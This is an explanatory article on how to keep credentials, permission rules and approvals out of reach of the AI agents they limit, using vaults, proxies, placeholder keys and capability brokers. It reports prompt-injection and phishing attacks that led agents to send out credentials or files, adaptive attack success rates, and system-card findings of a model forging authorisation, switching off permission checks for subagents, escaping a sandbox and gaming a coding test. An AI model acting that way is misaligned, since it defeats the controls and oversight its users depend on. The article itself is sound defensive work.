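# Keeping credentials and permission rules out of reach of the AI agent they limit

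## What gives an agent its authority, and why the model cannot guard it

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that the model's output can change things such as files, mailboxes, databases and bank balances. Each change needs authority. A mail server responds because the software presented a valid token. A payment goes through because the recipient is on an approved list or because a manager clicked a button. Tokens, lists and clicks are all recorded as data, often stored on the machine the agent works on and sometimes included in the text the model reads.

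A limit that the agent can rewrite or give away no longer limits it. Engineers have several ways to prevent this, many adapted from operating-system research of the 1970s and 1980s. Nearly all start from the premise that the language model cannot enforce its own limits.

### The loop and the data around it

Most of an agent is conventional software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, defines agents as hybrids that combine a model, a memory, a set of tools (functions that fetch information or change something) and the environment those tools touch. The code that connects these parts is called the harness. On each pass, it builds the model's input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task, descriptions of the tools and the results so far. The model returns text. To request a tool call,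 it writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The harness parses the request, runs or refuses it, appends the result to the input and calls the model again, until the model returns an answer without a tool call.

The model never opens a file or sends a payment itself. It outputs text, and other software acts on that text, so permission rules can be enforced before the software acts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, tool calls pass through proxies outside the model that apply network and file policy. Such checks are much less effective when the tool is a command shell, because one approved command can start a program that reads every file the user can read. A harness that inspects only the wording of the command does very little to limit what that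 program can do.

A hypothetical company runs an agent that reads emailed invoices and pays them through its bank's API. The company allows payments of up to 5,000 euros each, and only to suppliers on a list. Even this routine job needs most kinds of authority-bearing data, meaning data whose possession or content decides what the agent can do.

| Data | What it decides | Where it usually sits | In the invoice agent |
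|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Which services answer | Environment variables, files in the home directory, the system keychain, sometimes the prompt | The tokens for the bank and the mailbox |
| Signing keys | Whose statements other systems accept as genuine | Key files, a separate server, a hardware module | The key that signs payment orders |
| Policies | Which calls may run, with which arguments | System prompt, settings file, harness code, policy server | The supplier list and the 5,000-euro limit |
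| Permission settings | Which tools run without a question to the user, which folders and hosts are open | Project or user settings files, settings that an administrator pushes to the machine | Whether a payment waits for a human click |
| Approvals | Whether one particular exception may go ahead | The conversation, the harness's memory, a database | The finance manager's consent to a larger invoice |
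| Trust labels | Which text counts as instruction and which as mere data | Markers in the prompt, metadata in the harness | The mark showing that an email came from outside |

The agent's permission context is all of this data in force at a given moment. Where the data is stored matters more than what kind it is. The model reads everything in its prompt, and programs that the agent starts normally inherit its environment variables. Any file tool can read a file unless a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what the agent's code can touch) blocks it, and a settings file in the working folder is often writable too. If the data is on a separate server, the agent sees only the server's answers. In Claude Cowork, for example, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine where the agent's code runs gets a narrower token for the session, which Anthropic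 can revoke without affecting the user's own credentials.

It matters whether the agent can reach these credentials because most of them are bearer credentials. RFC 6750, the 2012 internet standard by Michael Jones and Dick Hardt, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Anyone who reads the token can therefore use it, and the bank cannot tell whether a request came from the harness, a script the agent wrote, or a stranger.

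### Four ways a limit fails

The company's limit can fail because the model reads a secret, forges an authorisation, chooses its own rule, or sends a secret out.

The first risk is that the agent can read the credential. The bank token sits in an environment variable, and the agent has a shell because some invoices need converting from unusual file formats. When a conversion fails, the agent prints its environment to find out why, which puts the token in the model's input and probably in a log. Nobody has stolen the token, but the model can now write its own request to the bank and bypass the check that the harness applies to its payment tool.

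An agent can produce a false approval without breaking any cryptography. Suppose invoices above 5,000 euros require the finance manager's consent, and the payment tool accepts that consent as an argument that the model fills in. The model can then supply an approval that no manager gave. It may do this by mistake, for example when an email contains the phrase "as agreed with your finance department" and the model passes this along as consent. The agent can also create false approvals if they are recorded in a folder it can write to.

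The supplier list might be a spreadsheet in the working folder, because the accounts staff like to edit it there. An employee tells the agent to sort out whatever is blocking a payment, and the agent adds the missing supplier. The check still runs, but the payment passes because the agent wrote the rule it is checked against.

The agent can also leak a secret. If it includes a token in a reply to a supplier, a web request or an attachment, someone else can use that token from a machine where the company runs no software. Leaking a secret is a separate failure from reading one, because the agent has to read some secrets to do its work. For example, it needs to see account statements to reconcile payments, but it should not send them to a supplier.

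### Three sources of risk and one boundary

Anthropic sorts the risks of an agent by origin. A user may direct the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. An outside attacker may work through the agent's tools, files or network, or attack the harness itself. Kim and colleagues classify adversaries by access, and add an internal adversary who can tamper with the model's training or the agent's memory.

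The misbehaving model is the least familiar of these, but there are published examples. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports behaviour even closer to the failures above. Monitoring of the company's internal use found the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, which is a forged authorisation. Very rarely, the model started subordinate agents with permission checks switched off, which is a self-chosen rule. These events made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in them the model was pursuing the user's task, not a goal of its own. The *System Card* also reports that some training environments had inadvertently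 rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the habit carried over to other environments.

A designer could address each origin separately, with terms of use for the users, better training for the model and filters for the attackers. All three are worth having, but a boundary on what the agent can reach works even when nobody knows which origin is responsible. If the bank token never enters the agent's environment, the agent cannot leak it, whoever or whatever prompted the attempt.

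An attacker's instructions can also reach the agent through a legitimate user. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher phished an employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. The company's model-level defences check for departures from the user's intent, and they found nothing anomalous because the user had submitted the request. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped the attack, namely a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach and a network control that blocks the transmission regardless of intent.

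Keeping permission rules out of the agent's reach does not prevent harm from actions the rules allow. For example, a fraudulent invoice for 4,900 euros in the name of a listed supplier passes every rule the company wrote.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is the one outside attack peculiar to language models. The agent follows instructions in text that it should treat only as data. Kim and colleagues call the attack direct when the attacker's words are in the user's input, and indirect when they are in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had wanted that. The attacker can send the same email to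 a thousand inboxes, so there is no need to pick a victim.

The invoice agent could hardly be better placed for this. Its job is to read mail from strangers and then move money.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) place prompt injection in an old family of flaws where control and data travel in one channel. The family includes SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. SQL injection was fixed by parameterised queries rather than by better recognition of hostile input. These queries set the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, so the database cannot parse that text as a command. This fix depends on SQL having a grammar. Natural language has no such line between instruction and content, and developers train models to follow instructions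 wherever they occur. Citing measurements by Zverev and colleagues that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably gives current models a usable separation, Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the separation has to come from outside the model, and that injection in an agent with tools is a problem of authorisation more than of content.

The authorisation problem also has an old name, the confused deputy. Norm Hardy used it in 1988 to describe a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to put its debugging output in a file and gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own permission on the user's behalf without distinguishing it from the user's.

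A deputy can be confused because it has ambient authority, meaning permission that a program exercises because of its identity, without stating which permission it is using or for whom. The invoice agent has the same weakness. The sender of an email has no access to the company's bank, but the agent does, and every payment request it makes carries the company's full authority, whether the idea came from the accounts department or from line nine of an attachment. An attacker can also exploit this authority with false data alone, without injecting an instruction. Kim and colleagues list attacker-supplied values for financial parameters as a separate kind of attack, which would include a changed account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice. One classical remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names one object and carries the right to use it, so a request can use only the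 rights that came with it.

### Why an instruction is not enforcement

The easiest way to impose the 5,000-euro limit is to write it in the system prompt, along with the rule never to pay anyone off the list. The model will nearly always comply. Better models may comply more often, but an instruction in the prompt will still not be equivalent to a check in code.

The comparison fails because the sentence in the prompt meets none of the conditions for a reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a component that validates every access against a policy. It must be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough for someone to verify. Nothing forces the model to apply the sentence before producing a payment request, and the sentence is only one influence on the output among thousands of other words. Anyone with an email address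 can add text to this agent's input, and that text also influences the output. Nobody can verify by inspection the mechanism that turns the sentence into behaviour, because it is a network of billions of numbers.

The limit can go in the harness instead. Before the harness calls the bank, a few lines of code compare the recipient with the list and the amount with 5,000. These lines run on every call to the payment tool, the email's wording doesn't affect them, and a reviewer can read them in a minute.

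The harness's checks meet Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor only if the data they rely on is out of reach. If the agent can read the bank token, it can bypass the harness, and the check is no longer always invoked. An outsider with a leaked token can do the same. If the agent can edit the supplier list or write its own approvals, the check is not tamperproof, however sound the code. A designer who replaces the comparison with a second language model, asked whether the payment looks all right, gives up verifiability.

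### How well models resist in tests

None of this would matter much in practice if models almost always ignored injected instructions, and on some tests they look close to doing so. In May 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI systems to test them. Single attempts succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what the model does, the success rate was 5 to 6%.

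Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, did similarly well on a different Gray Swan benchmark with 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen, compared with 9.2% within fifteen for the best model from another developer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August that, in OpenAI's own tests of its GPT-5.6 models, direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Attacks using instructions hidden in material that the agent processes succeeded 2.94 to 3.77% of the time across the three versions.

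If the 0.1% rate carried over to email, an attack sent to a thousand inboxes would still compromise one agent on average. A bigger problem is that the competition attacks were a fixed set, collected beforehand. For its coding tests, Anthropic also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the 40 test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning, with and without probes, which are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

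| Model | Without probes | With probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, which is fair because real attackers rarely get to rehearse on the exact target, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The Fable 5.1 figure also includes responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable's place when a safety classifier flags a request as touching on cybersecurity. The older model answered about 64% of the requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826. Fable 5.1 may be that robust, but the requests the classifier let through to it may also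 have been tamer. Either way, someone designing a harness can't assume that the model that resists injection will be the one that answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated three weeks later, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, and the company released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The rates will keep changing, but the gap between fixed and adaptive tests is a more durable finding, and it applies equally to the defences that researchers have built around models.

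*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the defences that failed were of different kinds. Attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two of them, marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it and repeating the user's instruction after that text. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against the detectors PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 96% of the time against a model fine-tuned to resist injection. Human attackers reached a 100% success rate.

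### What model-level defences are still good for

Such defences are still worth keeping despite these numbers. The structural argument by Narisetty and colleagues shows that defences inside the model give no guarantee, not that they always fail. Against the trained attacker, probes cut successful attempts on Opus 5 from about nine in ten to fewer than two in ten. In a separate test of browsing agents, probes together with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios. Those attacks had been developed against an older model, so the result is weak evidence of protection against a determined adversary, though it is probably good evidence of protection against opportunistic attackers, who send the same email to everybody.

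Model-layer defenses also help where no hard boundary exists. Some agents have to run on a developer's own machine with broad access, and there, according to Anthropic, the model layer has to compensate. Claude Code's auto mode, which has a classifier approve commands in place of the user, catches about 83% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Missing 17% of overeager actions would be unacceptable in a hard boundary, but the classifier is useful as a second layer behind a sandbox.

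Some harmful actions break no rules. A 4,900-euro invoice from a listed supplier, with a new account number and a slightly wrong letterhead, passes any check on names and amounts. A model that reads the invoice may be the only component able to identify it as suspicious and stop the payment, and it can do so without holding the bank token.

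## Moving credentials out of the agent's environment

Most developers give an agent its keys the way they give them to any other program, in an environment variable or a configuration file. This was tolerable when developers had written or chosen every program that could read the keys. But an agent writes new programs as it works, and each of them can read the keys too. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) traces the resulting failures to the agent's ability to both use and reveal the same bearer credential.

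Keys also accumulate in the agent's environment. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a March 2026 audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file exported twelve API keys, including a GitHub access token and credentials for Amazon's model service. On two machines, any process could read the agent framework's credentials file.

### Leaks with and without an attacker

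In an internal phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. It could do this because the keys were in a plain file in the employee's home directory, and it had the employee's access to that file. Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. All 25 runs used one prompt, so the count shows how reliably that prompt worked but is weak evidence about phishing in general. The team later discussed the prompt in the company's chat system. When someone noticed that some internal agents read the chat, the team added a marker string to the thread to detect whether any agent had picked up the text.

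In November 2026, a coding assistant apparently leaked working passwords without an attacker's involvement. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the news site TechRadar dated 22 November, reports that the assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and read all the computer's variables instead. The headline mentions production passwords, tokens for an HR system, and ten sessions in which the assistant read entire configuration files.

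The only evidence for this is the assistant's own admission, which can be wrong because a model generates an account of its past actions the same way it generates any other text. TechRadar tags the article with the names of a security vendor, NordLayer, and its product AI Scout, so the story probably came from the vendor. No other outlet seems to have confirmed it. A record of the commands the assistant ran and the data it sent would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published one.

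The evidence that agents expose secrets in routine work is much better. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. They searched the files for secrets and ran suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials. They found leaks in 520 skills, 83 of them malicious and 437 careless. Of the 1,371 security issues they attributed to carelessness, 73.5% came from print and logging statements. On an ordinary server, such a statement writes a key to a log that few people open. But agent frameworks feed printed output back to the model, so the key enters the model's input, and the model can repeat it when answering a later question.

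### Git and the vault in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs long tasks for its customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put the harness, the session's log and the sandbox in one container. Code that Claude wrote ran beside the credentials, so to steal tokens, an attacker only had to inject an instruction that persuaded Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

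The engineers moved the harness out of the container, partly because the whole session was lost when the container crashed. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending an input and receiving text. The engineers then used two methods to keep tokens away from the code in the sandbox.

Before the agent starts work, the service uses the repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox. It also adds the token to the local "remote", the setting that tells Git, the version-control program, where to send changes. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token.

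Taken literally, this is weaker protection than it sounds, because Git normally keeps the remote's address, including any token written into it, in a plain text file that code in the sandbox could open. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent reviewer, hi120ki, also describes the token as embedded in the remote but concludes that sandbox code has no way to access credentials. With ordinary Git, both cannot be true. *Managed Agents*, a developer reference for the service, instead describes a proxy that adds the token to Git traffic after the request has left the sandbox, which would keep the token out of reach of sandbox code. The reference may describe a later version or just give more detail. The Git configuration file in a running sandbox would show which design is in use.

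For other services, Anthropic uses a vault, a store of credentials outside the sandbox. Many of these services connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a model, and use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. The customer saves an OAuth token in the vault. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the secret fields are write-only, so the API never returns them. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault, calls the service and returns the result. Someone who stole the session token could presumably make calls through the proxy, but could not obtain the OAuth token.

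### A placeholder instead of the key

Command-line programs are harder to serve this way, because many won't start without a key in an environment variable. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on a developer's machine, give these programs a placeholder key. The user stores the real key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain, and only the placeholder is in the sandbox. When a program in the sandbox sends a request, a proxy on the host intercepts it and checks whether it has a key for that destination. If so, the proxy overwrites the authentication header with the real key and forwards the request. The harness also runs inside the sandbox, so it has only a placeholder even for the key it uses to call the model.

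Docker documents several exceptions:

- The proxy inserts keys only into encrypted requests. It forwards ordinary HTTP without them, and does not remove credentials that the program itself supplied.
- On a Linux machine with no keychain, stored secrets go into a file that only file permissions protect.
- A kit, the package that sets up a sandbox for a particular agent, can turn on an OAuth option that sends the real token into the sandbox.
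- Keys for SSH, a protocol for remote logins that Git also uses, stay on the host, but programs in the sandbox can ask the host to sign with them. A hijacked agent cannot copy such a key, but it can use it to log in wherever the network policy allows or to sign code in the developer's name.

Anthropic later added placeholders to Managed Agents as well, according to its *New in Claude Managed Agents*, and OpenAI uses them in its Agents API. In Anthropic's version, a customer can limit each key to particular hosts or choose "unrestricted". If the customer chooses "unrestricted", the sandbox's network policy is the only limit on where the secret can go, according to Anthropic's API reference. Pluto Security's *securing claude managed agents* found that the default network policy allows access to the whole internet. With an unrestricted key and the default policy, the proxy would put the real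 key into a request to any server, including an attacker's.

### The keychain in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine only a revocable session token. On the host, the agent's code can access only the folder the user selected and a settings folder.

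The harness originally ran inside the virtual machine too, and when the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the harness to the host and left only code execution inside. It considers the security impact minimal, because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code. But the harness now runs on the host, where the keychain is, so a flaw in the harness could expose more than before. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, programs that provide tools on the user's own computer, to the host. It treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

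None of this protects a password saved in a spreadsheet in the selected folder. A hijacked agent can read and damage anything in that folder. In one attack that an outsider disclosed to Anthropic, the agent sent files out through an approved domain.

### A proxy beside each agent

Maiti's design for the healthcare company uses Kubernetes, a system that runs containers in groups called pods. Each agent's pod gets a second container, called a sidecar, that holds the keys. To call a model or GitHub, the agent sends a request to a local address without including a key. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. It can also limit the rate and size of requests and block requests to destinations that are not on an approved list.

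The abstract describes this architecture as deployed, but a later section describes it as the current migration target. In the newest version the fleet had run, dated 9 March 2026, the keys were still in a file that only its owner could read. The paper's 90 days of results therefore reflect tighter file permissions, firewalls and cleanup, and are not evidence about the sidecar.

One of the network rules lets the company's security-audit agents reach Google Cloud's metadata endpoint, where a program on a cloud machine can usually obtain a token for the machine's own identity. With that access, an agent may not need any of the sidecar's keys.

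The table compares the designs as their makers describe them.

| Arrangement | What the model sees | What the harness sees | Trusted component | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git in Managed Agents | Files and the output of Git commands | No token | The set-up code and the Git proxy | Read the repository and push changes; copy the token if it is in the sandbox |
| Vault and proxy in Managed Agents | Tool descriptions and results | No service credentials | The vault and the proxy | Call every connected tool with the rights the user granted |
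| Docker's placeholder | The placeholder | The placeholder | The host's proxy and keychain | Send any request to which the proxy will add a key |
| Cowork's keychain | The selected folder, command output, possibly the session token | Runs on the host, outside the virtual machine | The host, its keychain and the virtual machine software | Change the selected folder; use the session token until Anthropic revokes it |
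| Sidecar | Replies from services | A local address, no keys | The sidecar and Kubernetes' store of secrets | Send any request that the sidecar's rules allow |

### A vendor tests its own vault

Few tests of these boundaries have been published. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault that their employer, Corvic AI, sells. Code in the vault's sandbox receives the name of a connection, and the vault adds the credential outside the sandbox.

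The team ran code in the sandbox to look for keys in environment variables, in twelve usual file locations and at two cloud metadata addresses. The code also sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach a key to a request going to the wrong destination. As a control, the code made a GitHub request that needed authentication, because a sandbox with no network would have passed every other check. The GitHub request succeeded and no key turned up, so the vault passed all 16 probes. A connection to another service failed, without leaking anything, because the vault put the key in a header and the service needed it in the web address.

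The vendor's sixteen probes are a modest test. They did not include redirects, a destination that an attacker had taken over, or a hijacked model. The team suggests that the most valuable next step is to run an established injection benchmark against a vault.

### Whether a narrow token would be enough

Anthropic's engineers considered a simpler fix for Managed Agents, leaving tokens in the sandbox and narrowing what each one permits. They call this an obvious mitigation, but object that it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, while Claude keeps getting smarter.

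A server that accepts a token only for reading will refuse to write, however capable the model is, unless the server has a bug. But a token's permitted actions can let an agent do more than the issuer intended. Suppose a token allows an agent to push code to one repository, and the company's build server runs any code pushed there, using the keys to the company's website. The issuer thought the token was narrow, but it gives the agent control of the website. More capable models are better at finding these indirect routes. Anthropic has observed that they make fewer mistakes but more often get around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

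The objection is sound, but it also applies to Anthropic's own remedy. An agent behind a Git proxy can still push the same code to the same repository, and the build server will run it. Moving the token out doesn't change what the account may do, but it stops the agent from copying the token, so nobody can use it from another machine or after the session ends. It also forces every request through a component that can log or refuse it.

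Kenney and colleagues reach a similar view in a risk assessment that scores each threat by likelihood times impact, with a maximum of 25. They estimate that a vault cuts the risk of a key going to the wrong destination from 20 to 4, but cuts the risk from a connection with too many privileges only from 20 to 15. These scores are expert opinion, not measurements.

According to NHI Mgmt Group's *ai agent identity risk is really a machine identity problem*, which draws on another firm's blog post, a coding agent at a company called PocketOS found an unscoped token in a codebase and deleted the company's production data and backups in nine seconds. A token limited to the agent's task would not have allowed this, and the agent could not have found a token stored elsewhere. The incident supports both precautions, but it does not test Anthropic's claim, which is about tokens that somebody had already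 tried to limit.

Anthropic relies on narrow scoping for Cowork's session token. The ability to revoke the token reduces the risk, but someone still has to judge what a capable model could do with it before it is revoked. For the invoice agent, it is sensible both to keep the bank token in a broker (a trusted program that makes the payments for the agent) and to ask the bank for a token that can do little besides make payments.

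### What a reviewer asks

A reviewer can test whether anything the agent runs can read a working credential by checking the environment variables, the home directory, the repository's configuration and the metadata address from inside the sandbox. The conflicting accounts of Git in Managed Agents are a good reason not to rely on the documentation.

The reviewer also needs to know who can change the trusted component. Docker lets users fetch a key by running a helper program on the host, and tells them to keep that program and everything it loads outside folders the sandbox can write to, because otherwise the agent could edit a program that the host later runs. The reviewer should also know what an intruder would find in the vault. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored with their hosted applications,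 and advised them to replace the keys. Kenney and colleagues cite this as a sign of how hosted platforms concentrate credentials.

A proxy can keep the key out of the request that the agent writes, but the agent may still receive the key in the reply, because some services repeat the request's headers in error messages. For what it calls custom secrets, Docker's proxy masks the inserted value in replies, even in several common encodings. It does not inspect WebSocket messages, and it can miss a secret that a service splits across fields. A reviewer can test for leaks by provoking an error and checking the tool result for the key.

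Kenney and colleagues advise stripping authentication headers, cookies and signed URLs from logs, while keeping the connection name and the decision to allow or refuse the request. They also advise blocking keys that users paste into the chat, because those bypass the vault and stay in the conversation history.

When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the command in a settings file in the project folder, often word for word, including any password it contains. Some developers then publish the folder. The security firm Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Some were in saved chat transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Another firm,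 GitGuardian, counted 31,088 secrets, of which 5,343 worked when it found them, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026). The head of Claude Code's development said the team was considering built-in scanning for secrets and changes to how permissions work.

An agent reloads any secret stored in its memory or instruction files each time it starts. Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in the files that tell agents how to work on a project. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so a search of the usual places would have missed it. Screenshots can expose secrets too. *PixelLeak*, by the security company Glow, reports more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. Coding agents had attached many of these images to their work for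 reviewers to see.

Finally, the reviewer should ask how quickly the company can replace a leaked key, when it last cancelled one at the service that issued it, and how long that took. Deleting a key from a file does not disable it, and copies may remain elsewhere. The healthcare company removed the keys from its agents' start-up files on the day it found them, but it saved backups of those files. Chen and colleagues found that keys developers had deleted from 107 original repositories survived in more than 50 forks, the separate copies that other people maintain.

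## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot copy, widen or forge

Moving the bank token into a broker stops the invoice agent from leaking it, but an email with hidden instructions can still make the agent request a payment. The broker then becomes a confused deputy, because it adds the token and sends the request to the bank.

The broker therefore needs limits on what it will do, and the agent must not be able to widen them or forge a permission with wider limits. Some designs keep the limits in the broker's records. Others write them into the token and use cryptography to stop the holder from changing them.

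### An approved domain and an outsider's key

The simplest limit is a list of approved destinations. An outsider disclosed to Anthropic an attack on Claude Cowork that sent the user's files to a destination on that list, Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs in order to work. A malicious file in the user's folder had given the agent the attacker's API key, so the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only where the request was going. Keeping the user's credentials in the keychain made no difference, because the attack didn't need them.

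Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks headers that would make the server fetch data from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. The agent's code runs there too, so an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass the proxy.

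Anthropic now suggests treating each entry in the list of approved domains as a grant of capabilities, because approving a domain opens up every function behind it. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. If the invoice company approves its bank's API address, the agent can reach the functions for making payments, setting up standing orders, changing contact details and anything else the API offers. Only the rights of the token in the request limit what the agent can do there.

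### Paying an invoice through CapSeal

CapSeal, a prototype broker that Jin and colleagues wrote in Rust, checks much more than the destination. It runs on the same computer as the agent, which sees it as a set of ordinary MCP tools. Instead of a key, the agent gets a handle that refers to one narrow permission in the broker's records. Each use of a credential involves six stages. For an invoice of 1,200 euros, they would go like this:

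1. The agent registers with the broker over a local channel. The operating system tells the broker which process is at the other end, so the agent cannot pass itself off as another program.
2. The agent requests a capability to pay suppliers with the company's bank token, which it refers to by name. The request includes a scope: one method (POST), the bank's host, the path for payments, and a schema that describes the permitted request body.
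3. The policy engine compares the request with the company's rules. It grants the capability, refuses it, or asks for further approval.
4. The agent invokes the capability by sending the handle, the payment details and some data that prevents replay.
5. The broker checks all of this, adds the bank token and sends the payment request. It removes any credentials from the bank's reply before returning it to the agent.
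6. The broker records the transaction in a log with a cryptographic chain, so that later tampering is detectable.

Much depends on the third stage because the agent's request includes the scope. A hijacked agent can therefore request a wide scope, and the later stages will enforce whatever the policy engine granted.

At the fifth stage, the broker first compares the method, host and path with the scope. It then checks the size of the request and its headers, and refuses any authorisation header that the agent has supplied. This refusal would have caught the outsider's key in the Cowork attack, provided the agent could reach the network only through the broker. Finally, the broker checks the body against the schema. The paper puts this check after the broker inserts the key in one description and before any use of the key in another, which is the safer order.

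A schema for payments can require a recipient's account number, an amount and a reference, and forbid other fields. It can also accept only the suppliers' account numbers, which, unlike a list of names, would stop a payment to a changed account number. But CapSeal's schema language, JSON Type Definition, cannot set a maximum amount, so the 5,000-euro limit would have to be a rule in the policy engine, which the broker checks again at each invocation.

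The replay protection stops anyone from recording a valid payment message and sending it again. Each invocation includes a sequence number that only goes up, a nonce (a value that the agent may use only once) and a timestamp in milliseconds. The broker accepts the message only if it meets four conditions:

- It belongs to an active session.
- Its handle is valid and has not expired.
- The sequence number, nonce and timestamp are fresh.
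- The handle's quota of calls is not used up.

The handle also doesn't work outside the session and channel for which the broker issued it, so there is little point in stealing it.

None of this prevents the agent from paying the same invoice twice, because a second request with a new nonce counts as a new message. To prevent that, the broker or the bank would have to record which invoice numbers have been paid. Similarly, the quota of ten payments per handle limits the agent's total payments only if the policy engine also limits how many handles the agent can get.

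CapSeal is stricter about SSH than Docker's sandboxes, which let the agent ask for signatures. Jin and colleagues reject that approach because it is hard to control what the agent then does with its access. Their broker runs the remote command itself. The capability fixes the host, the user and the start of the command. It also limits how many arguments the agent can add and how much output it gets back, to three arguments and 2,048 bytes in the paper's example. The broker compares the server's key with a copy in the capability, so a machine that has taken over the host's name but lacks its key fails the check. However, developers must adapt tools that expect ordinary SSH access.

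All these protections fail if the agent gains root access (full control of the computer), because it could then read keys from the broker's memory or replace the broker with another program. Jin and colleagues treat this as out of scope. They describe how the broker could run in a hardware-protected area of the processor, but their prototype does not do this.

### What CapSeal's tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that give the agent the secret directly. They used scripts with fixed prompts that asked the agent to reveal a key, use a key outside its permitted scope, or do a legitimate task. The table shows the share of trials with each outcome.

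| Outcome | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use over HTTP | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use over SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate HTTP task completed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Legitimate SSH task completed | 1.000 | 1.000 |

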